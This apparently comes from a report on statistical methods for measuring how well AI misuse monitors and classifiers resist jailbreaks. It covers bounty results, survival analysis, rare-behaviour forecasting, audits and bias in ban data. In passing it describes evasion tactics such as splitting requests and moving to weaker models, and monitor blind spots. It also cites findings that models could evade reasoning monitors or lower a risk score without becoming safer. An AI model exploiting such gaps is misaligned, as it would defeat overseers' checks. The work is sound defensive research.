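The same calculation weakens one of the strongest results for the final system of Cunningham and colleagues. Red-teamers found no jailbreak that got this system to answer all eight questions at half detail, but they had found four for the oldest system. Zero in 198,000 queries gives an upper bound of about 1.5 per 100,000, which is higher than the oldest system's estimated rate of about 0.6 per 100,000 (four in 695,000). If the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be a 37% chance (0.778⁴) that all four jailbreaks would turn up in the oldest system, because it received 77.8% of the queries.

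Counting people often makes more sense than counting queries. None of the 183 active participants in the 2024 bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe found a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.6% (3/183), or 16 successes among 1,000 similar people. This bound is much higher than one based on queries, but it is easier to defend because different participants are more nearly independent than one participant's successive messages. It also assumes that future participants would have similar skill, time and rewards.

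A developer measuring rare failures has to choose between realistic tests and precise estimates. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) observes that testing on a fixed, realistic sample of prompts keeps behaviours at their natural frequencies but reveals little about very rare ones. To show directly that fewer than one prompt in a million causes a failure, a tester would need to run about three million prompts without a failure.

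### How many successful strategies has nobody used yet?

A corpus that sorts successful evasions by strategy can also give an idea of what is missing from it. Suppose it contains 120 successful evasions that used 30 strategies. Twelve strategies appear once, six appear twice, and the other 12 account for the remaining 96 successes. If many strategies appear only once, there are probably others that could have appeared but happened not to.

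Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to calculate this at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts. The Good–Turing estimator is:

chance that the next success uses a new strategy ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of strategies seen exactly once and n is the number of successes. In the example, f₁/n is 12/120, or 10%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls the estimated quantity the "missing mass", the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared. A common approximation for the standard error is √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂) / n, where f₂ is the number of strategies seen twice. In the example, this is about 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 2% to 18%.

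A different formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many strategies exist in total:

total ≈ strategies seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

With the same numbers, this gives 30 + 144/12, or 42 strategies, 12 of them unseen. Chao's formula gives a lower-bound estimate, because strategies that people almost never use barely affect the counts, and there could be any number of them.

Both results depend heavily on how finely the analyst divides strategies. Suppose a second analyst decides that three of the strategies seen twice are each two different strategies. There are now 33 strategies, 18 seen once and three seen twice. The estimated chance that the next successful attack uses a new strategy rises from 10% to 15%, and the estimated total number of strategies rises from 42 to 87, even though the attacks are the same. A developer should fix the definitions before counting, have two people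 label the same attacks, and report how much the labelers' disagreements change the estimates.

The estimators also assume that successes are independent draws from an unchanging mix of strategies. Human attackers copy one another, which makes a popular strategy look more popular and can hide how many others are possible. Counting each strategy once per person removes repeats by the same attacker, but not strategies copied from other attackers. Blocking a common strategy also changes the mix, because the people who relied on it will look for another. The 10% applies only to another success from the same sort of people. Someone who has read the developer's published list of known attacks and deliberately avoids them is much more likely to use a new one.

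The calculation can use either successes alone or all attempts. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) describes a version that divides by the total number of draws when only some of the items drawn are interesting. If the 120 successes came from 60,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt both succeeds and uses a new strategy is about 12/60,000, or 0.02%.

That method is meant for deciding which of several sources to ask next, and a developer could use it to divide a red-teaming budget. Suppose a smaller professional team has produced three strategies seen only once in 5,000 attempts. Its rate is 0.06%, three times the larger group's, so its next attempt is more likely to find something new. But the comparison is very rough with only three such strategies, and a professional's attempt may take longer or cost more.

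An analyst can estimate how many new strategies will appear over a longer period, in which people produce t times as many successes as they have so far. For small t, the estimate is mainly f₁t − f₂t². Another 60 successes (t = 0.5) would bring about 12 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.25, or 4.5 new strategies, before smaller corrections for strategies seen three or more times. Beyond t = 1, the later terms can swing between large positive and negative values. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how much knowledge language models have but have not yet expressed, uses a smoothed version that gives these terms less weight. Smoothing makes longer forecasts more stable, but the assumption of an unchanging mix becomes less plausible the further ahead the forecast goes.

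### How long does a first success take?

Cunningham and colleagues also report the red-teamers' own estimates of how long their attacks took to develop. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours. The only one in the final system took 30 hours, which the researchers note was longer than the fastest discovery in any other system.

The fastest time is a poor basis for comparison because it depends on how many discoveries there were. If discovery times averaged 30 hours and followed an exponential distribution (one in which the chance of success in the next hour never changes), the fastest of 13 would take 2.3 hours on average. The oldest system's fastest time would almost certainly have been shorter even if attacks on it had taken just as long to develop as attacks on newer systems.

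A worse problem with averages is that they leave out everyone who failed. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and nearly all of that time produced no high-risk vulnerability. When someone gives up after 50 hours, the analyst knows only that success would have taken longer than that. Statisticians call such a time censored. An analyst who drops censored times will underestimate the monitor, and one who assumes those people could never have succeeded will overestimate it.

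The simplest way to include censored times is to assume a constant rate of discovery and divide the total hours worked by the number of successes. For the final system, this gives one high-risk vulnerability per 1,736 hours of work by the whole group, though the person who found it reported working only 30 hours. With one success, the Poisson interval for the group estimate runs from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

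The Kaplan–Meier estimator does not need a constant rate. Researchers use it for many kinds of waiting time, including how long flaws persist in program code in *On the Prevalence, Evolution, and Impact of Code Smells in Simulation Modelling* (2024). It estimates the chance that an attacker has still not succeeded by time t:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all success times up to t

At each time someone succeeds, dᵢ is the number who succeed and nᵢ is the number still trying just before. Suppose ten people attack a monitor. Two give up at 5 hours, one succeeds at 10, three give up at 20, one succeeds at 30, two give up at 40, and the last is still trying when the programme ends at 100 hours.

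Eight people were still trying when the first success came, and four when the second came. The chance of no success by hour 30 is therefore 7/8 × 3/4, or about 66%, so the chance of a success is about 34%. Dividing the two successes by all ten people would give 20%, because that treats the five who had left by hour 30 as if they had kept trying without success until then.

The estimator assumes that the people who gave up were as likely to succeed as those who carried on, but people tend to leave when they are making no progress, so 34% is probably too high for the original ten. A participant who finds a jailbreak, keeps it secret and stops would instead push the estimate too low. A developer can reduce these errors by paying for a fixed number of hours or by asking people why they left.

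A single success per system can be informative if the difference is large enough. Davies reported a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours, based on one jailbreak for each of two systems. If both systems were equally hard to break and the times were exponentially distributed, the second would take at least 40 times as long as the first with probability 1/(1 + 40), or about 2.4%.

That is stronger statistical evidence than the vulnerability counts provide for Cunningham and colleagues' final system. But the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the 10-minute jailbreak was already public, while the second system required a new one. The comparison therefore partly measures which jailbreaks were public at the time. Davies also calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric".

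Effort can be measured in attempts instead of hours. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) had automated attackers try up to ten strategies for each harmful task against AI agents and recorded which strategy first succeeded. They add up the share of tasks broken within one strategy, within two, and so on up to ten. Suppose two agents each fail on half the tasks by the end. The total is 5 for an agent whose failures all come on the first strategy and 0.5 for one whose failures all come on the tenth, although both have an ordinary attack success rate of 50%.

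The framework also includes a hazard model, which estimates how a factor such as the attacker's language changes the chance that the next strategy succeeds, given that all earlier ones have failed. It compares results within each harmful task, so a language doesn't look dangerous just because attackers used it on easy tasks. The same adjustment would help with human data, since people choose which questions to attempt.

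Besides comparing monitors, these curves can help estimate risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) feeds two of them into a simulation of annual risk, one for a model with safeguards and one for a model without. The simulation also needs the number of attempts, how long attackers persist and the expected damage from each success. When someone in the simulation publishes a universal jailbreak, every attacker moves to the curve for the model without safeguards, at the point that matches their progress so far. For example, an attacker with a 20% chance of success after 100 hours on the model with safeguards might move to the ten-hour point on the other curve and continue from there. A curve based on a handful of human successes would make the estimated risk very uncertain.

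### Can a small test predict a much larger number of attempts?

Developers usually want to know how often attacks would succeed over far more attempts than they can test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who repeats an automated attack on the same question until it works. A forecast that assumes every question is equally hard is usually far too high, because the questions still unanswered after the tested attempts are mostly the hard ones. For example, if 40% of harmful questions yield an answer within 100 attempts, such a forecast predicts that 99.4% will yield one within 1,000.

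Feng and colleagues assume that the success probabilities of different questions follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They then predict:

success by N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success by n attempts) × (n/N)^α

α depends on how the successes are spread across questions, and it is small when many questions are very hard. In the example, α = 0.3 gives 70% success within 1,000 attempts and α = 0.1 gives 52%. Predictions of results at 1,000 attempts, made from results at 100, had an average error of 1.25 or 1.66 percentage points (the paper gives both figures), compared with about 12 for a simple baseline.

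They also found that the ranking of attack methods can reverse over repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A table of success rates from people who each tried once or twice could therefore rank the more dangerous method second. However, the formula assumes independent repetitions of the same attack, so it doesn't describe a person who learns from each failure and changes the attack.

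Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackle a related problem, in which the larger number consists of new prompts. Their method starts from the fact that a prompt which fails once may still work occasionally. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that one response to it contains the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score:

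ψ = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives −(log n + b)/a as the score that only one prompt in n should exceed. This means that −log p, where p is the original probability, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

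For example, suppose the best prompt in 100 works once in 10,000 tries and the best in 1,000 works once in 1,000. Then −log p (natural log) has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 5.18 for the best prompt in 10,000, a success probability of 0.6%. The best in 100,000 would work about 2% of the time, and the best in a million about 5%. A test of 1,000 prompts, with one response to each, would probably have recorded no successes.

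Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low only 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside the factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is useful as a warning, but a single forecast can be badly wrong.

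Many weak prompts can also add up to a serious risk. If 1,000 prompts each have a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63%.

A developer would apply the method to an output monitor by running each stored attempt many times with the monitor switched on and recording how often usable harmful output got through. Direct sampling takes a lot of computation when harmful output very rarely gets through. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a shortcut that samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference. The shortcut can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

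A harder problem is that Jones and colleagues had a language model write all the prompts for each substance from the same instructions, so the test prompts and the later ones were of the same kind. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Prompts from real users are more varied, and the method did worse on them. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply to toxic prompts from WildChat with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the next 2,050.

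Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that the forecast can fall far short when the test set lacks a rare, dangerous kind of prompt. In their experiment, prompts are designed to make a model reveal a password. Most came from ordinary jailbreak templates, but 0.32% had endings that an automated optimiser had tuned against the model. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no optimised prompt, while a later set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted only to the scores of ordinary prompts does not describe the optimised ones, even if it fits the ordinary ones well.

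They propose retraining the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold in the password experiment, but a gentler version of the training reduced it only 3.2-fold on the WildChat prompts. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply.

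## What does human evasion data leave out?

Good–Turing estimates and survival curves are based on attempts that somebody recorded and recognised as evasions. A successful evasion triggers no alert, so the attempts that matter most are the least likely to be included.

Suppose a monitor flags 95 attempts to get harmful output in a month, leaving aside any that the model refused. If people made 100 such attempts, the monitor caught 95% of them. If they made 1,000, it caught 9.5% and missed 905. The log of flagged attempts could be identical in both cases, so an operator can't work out the miss rate from it. A Good–Turing estimate doesn't help either, because a strategy that never triggers the monitor can't appear in the log.

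Figures from live traffic have the same gap. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of requests. That rate shows how rarely the system interrupts people, but it doesn't show how many harmful exchanges were among the other 99.95%.

Piet and colleagues argue that a new jailbreak that goes undetected on its first use will probably be detected soon afterwards if it works and many people adopt it. This is reasonable for shared jailbreaks, but if someone keeps a jailbreak private, there are no later users whose activity could expose it.

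### Auditing traffic that the monitor passed

The most direct remedy is to read a random sample of the exchanges that the monitor did not flag. If a share p of them are evasions, the chance of finding at least one in n reviews is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At five evasions per million exchanges, a random sample needs about 600,000 exchanges to have a 95% chance of containing at least one evasion. If each review takes two minutes, that is 20,000 hours, or a year's work for about ten people. The sample would contain three evasions on average. If the reviewers found only one, the 95% Poisson interval for the true rate would run from about 0.04 to 9.3 per million, too wide to be much use for comparing monitors.

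The calculation also assumes that reviewers never make a mistake. An operator can check this by having testers write harmful exchanges and mix them into the sample. If reviewers recognise 80 of 100 planted exchanges, the operator needs 750,000 reviews for the same chance of finding a real evasion. Real evasions may be harder to spot than planted ones, so even that could be too few. A language model could do the first reading. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 600 false alarms in 600,000 exchanges, few enough for people to check, but it might miss the same disguises that the monitor missed.

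Reviewers can save a lot of work by reading mostly the exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose unflagged traffic contains five evasions per million exchanges, and four of them are in the highest-scoring 1%. Reviewers would need to read about 7,500 exchanges from that 1% to have a 95% chance of finding an evasion. They would need to read about three million from the remaining 99% to have the same chance. Reviewers who focus on exchanges near the threshold therefore tend to miss the evasions that the monitor scored lowest.

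Developers can also rescore old traffic with a newer classifier. OpenAI lists offline detection alongside refusals and classifiers in its safeguards for its Astra models. Suppose a new classifier finds 60 exchanges that human reviewers confirm are harmful, and the old monitor had flagged 30 of them. If the two make independent errors, the old monitor catches about half of all harmful exchanges, so its 95 flags imply about 190 harmful exchanges in total. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

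The total of 190 is probably too low, because classifiers with similar training tend to miss the same things. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests that a probe would be a better second check than another text classifier, although recomputing activations takes more work than rescoring text. Piet and colleagues decided against using their own detector to select suspicious prompts for closer study, because it would have skipped any it had already missed. They screened the model's answers with a separate moderation tool instead.

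All these checks need stored traffic, and some customers use a service that stores none. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that covertly gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a zero-data-retention service, which hid the content. Many legitimate customers choose such services for privacy, so ending them would improve audits but sacrifice a lot of privacy.

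### People who stop at the payout

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the 2024 bounty might have found stronger attacks with sufficient incentives. An answer qualified for a reward if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so a participant who reached 55% had no reason to improve it and no score to show whether a change had helped.

Anthropic had not offered anyone money to reach full detail, which weakens the study's result at that standard. The result at half detail is better evidence because Anthropic had offered money for reaching it.

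Cunningham and colleagues later added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. On a reward of $20,000, one such answer would add $1,000. Someone who values their time at $100 an hour would spend at most ten more hours on it, and fewer if success were uncertain. The bonus gives people a reason to seek more detailed answers, but it also creates a new stopping point at 75%.

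A developer could instead pay specialists to improve the best reported attacks until progress stops. That would show how much detail a known attack can extract, but it wouldn't reveal attacks that participants never looked for because they had already earned their money.

### Attackers who stay away or stay silent

Sharma and colleagues describe their participants as only a subset of potential adversaries. Anthropic selected them partly for their ethics. This is sensible when people are trying to extract information about weapons, but it makes the participants a poor sample of the people the monitor is meant to stop.

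Even the count of 183 active participants can leave out skilled attackers. Participants needed to trigger three blocks to count as active, so the count would omit anyone who learned to evade the classifiers before then and told nobody.

People who join a bounty program aren't necessarily honest either. Anthropic's misuse report describes a criminal who claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Larger rewards should persuade some people to report what they find, but another criminal in the same report wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim. Although that price was for data, not a jailbreak, it suggests that Anthropic's top reward of $35,000 won't attract everyone.

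Misuse reports help fill this gap because they cover people who were attacking for their own purposes. But they have their own selection problem, since they include only people the company caught. Anthropic says it publishes its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. It also observes that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated actors, while more capable ones make their work look legitimate.

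A larger collection has the same problem. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. About 67% used AI to prepare for attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered.

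The share of banned accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Anthropic reads this as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous. That may be right, but better detection of higher-risk attackers could produce the same figures. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers were active in each half, and Anthropic caught 40% of the low-risk ones both times. If it caught 20% of the higher-risk attackers in the first half and 51% in the second, their share of banned accounts would rise from 33% to 56% with no change in who was attacking. The data is good evidence of what these 832 account holders did, but it reveals little about anyone else.

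Contests for people also leave out attempts by the guarded model itself to evade its monitor. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which concludes that models of this class could evade the company's monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. Human attempts are weak evidence about this risk because people work through prompts, whereas a model writes the text that the monitor reads and may not need to produce anything a human could use.

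### What people do after a ban

When an AI company bans an account, it usually can't see what the owner tries next. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the covert research platform in May 2026, but the platform's operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing it through consumer subscriptions under new identities. In another case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

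OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise reports that an influence operation, probably Russian, returned. It also describes attackers who move between companies' models. In one case, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that an actor it had disrupted was the same one Anthropic had flagged. A company that saw only its own logs could mistake an attacker who had moved to another company's model for one who had failed and given up.

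An operator is more likely to notice and ban somebody who tries often, so banned users are probably more persistent than the rest. Bans therefore distort Kaplan–Meier estimates of how long an evasion takes, which are reliable only if the people who leave are typical of those who stay.

Evasion data is also misleading when banned users open new accounts, because the log counts each account as a different person. Suppose someone needs 60 attempts to evade a monitor, and the operator bans them after the 20th and the 40th. The log then shows two people who failed after 20 attempts and a third who succeeded on their 20th. A developer would conclude that a beginner can sometimes succeed in 20 attempts, when the person who succeeded had already practiced 40 times.

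Linking accounts and sharing findings between companies can correct some of this, but it works least well against people who hide their identity carefully. Account records also don't always show how many people are involved. In Anthropic's report, one account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, a political hacker used stolen access keys for a month, so the activity appeared under the names of the keys' legitimate owners.

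An evasion dataset that treats every banned user as an attacker will mislabel some innocent people. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds and overturned about 1,700 bans, or about 3% of appeals. These figures leave out wrongly banned users who didn't appeal.

### Harms and languages that no contest covers

Sharma and colleagues do not establish how robust their classifiers would be outside a chatbot with preset questions about weapons. Anthropic found a much broader range of misuse in 2026, including cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons.

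Some of this misuse would be hard to turn into a contest question. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people. In two weeks, over 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed the service was entirely human. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, because the fraud was in what the studio had told its customers. These conversations would have scored zero on a rubric that counts items of dangerous information.

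Planted test cases are the quickest way to cover a new harm or language, because the developer doesn't have to wait for an attack. If the monitor catches all 300 planted cases of one kind, then by the rule of three its miss rate on similar cases is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Testing 20 kinds of harm in 15 languages to that standard would take 90,000 cases.

A language model could write that many test cases, but they would reflect its training and the developer's expectations. Translating English test cases is a particularly weak check, because people who use another language every day write with slang, allusions and mixed scripts that a translation leaves out. HaloGuard had a much higher miss rate in Hindi than in English, so a good result in one language is weak evidence of a good result in another.

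### Purpose that a transcript doesn't show

An analyst can't always tell from an exchange whether it was an evasion. The same answer about a toxin may help one researcher design a painkiller and another design a weapon.

Anthropic describes two research programmes that used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Its biological classifier let most of the work through, as intended, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. One researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. The request is suspicious, but Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its biological cases meant harm.

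Suppose a monitor passes 100 technical answers of this kind and two go to a weapons programme. Someone who knew the users' purposes would count two misses. If the text of all 100 answers looks alike, the monitor could have stopped those two only by blocking the other 98 as well. Anthropic concludes that no classifier in such areas can both permit the benefits and prevent the harm, because classifiers can't reliably identify what the user intends.

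Purpose is even harder to see when people divide their work. An Iranian actor asked Claude to build tools for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent once the actor split the work into smaller sessions. An estimate of the miss rate based only on the open requests would have been too low.

Looking at whole accounts helps. To find patterns of misuse, Anthropic has used its classifiers alongside Clio and hierarchical summarisation, two techniques for analysing large numbers of conversations. A single flag can also start a wider investigation. Anthropic discovered the covert research platform after its classifier blocked help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. The investigators were concerned partly because the work was planned for a military institute.

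Labels based on context can still be wrong. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In a case involving software for armed drones, eight of the group's nine accounts contained only normal freelance work. A developer who labelled everything from suspicious institutions or groups as misuse would add many harmless exchanges to the corpus.

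### What changes when the monitor changes

Even a complete record of last year's evasion attempts would show only how people responded to last year's monitor. Piet and colleagues' fixed detector got worse within months, even though they assumed nobody was adapting to it.

Some people respond to a stronger monitor by switching to another model. Anthropic found that a researcher planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals did all the work on its weaker models, because its classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. The company estimates that the help was mostly clerical. The covert research platform used other companies' models for prompts that Claude would refuse. In both cases, the best-protected model's log would contain fewer attempts, and an analyst couldn't tell from it whether people had given up or switched. Pushing someone to a weaker model is still a partial success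 for the developer.

Other attackers already automate their trial and error. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to modify it until none did. Those products were malware scanners, not output monitors.

Rescoring old traffic with a new monitor can't reveal how people will respond to it. The closest substitute is adaptive testing, in which skilled people and automated optimisers attack the new version before and after its release. The results apply only to that version and those attackers, so the developer has to repeat the tests after every substantial change.

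### Why an average gives no limit on the worst case

Many of the figures developers publish are averages over users or attempts. These averages help predict how much misuse to expect if the same kinds of people keep doing the same things, but they put almost no upper bound on what the most capable attacker can do.

Suppose 1,000 people attack a monitor, and their average chance of success per attempt is 0.1%. Everyone might have a 0.1% chance. Or one person might succeed every time while the other 999 always fail. In general, if N people have an average success probability m, then:

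m ≤ highest individual probability ≤ min(1, N × m)

With these numbers, the upper limit on one person's success rate is 1, so the average doesn't rule out somebody who always succeeds. Even when the limit is lower, it applies only to the people in the sample.

An attacker can turn a low average success rate into a high one by discarding the techniques that fail. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. If 12 techniques had worked, the success rate in the test would have been about 0.1%, but the lab could have expected a much higher rate using only those 12. The lab wanted the model's reasoning, not instructions for a weapon, but an attacker could use the same approach against an output monitor.

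A contest may also include nobody skilled enough to evade the monitor reliably. If one potential attacker in 1,000 could do so, a group of 183 chosen at random would have an 83% chance of including none of them. The organiser would need about 3,000 participants for a 95% chance of including at least one. Among 10,000 potential attackers there would be ten such people on average, and one of them could publish the method for the other attackers to use.

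Adaptive testing is better suited to this problem because it looks for the best attack instead of measuring the average one. Testers get time, tools, feedback and details of the defence, and the developer reports the strongest result anyone achieves. The results depend heavily on who the testers are, since experts outside Cunningham and colleagues' bounty found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed. The best attack that testers find proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a better attack may still exist.
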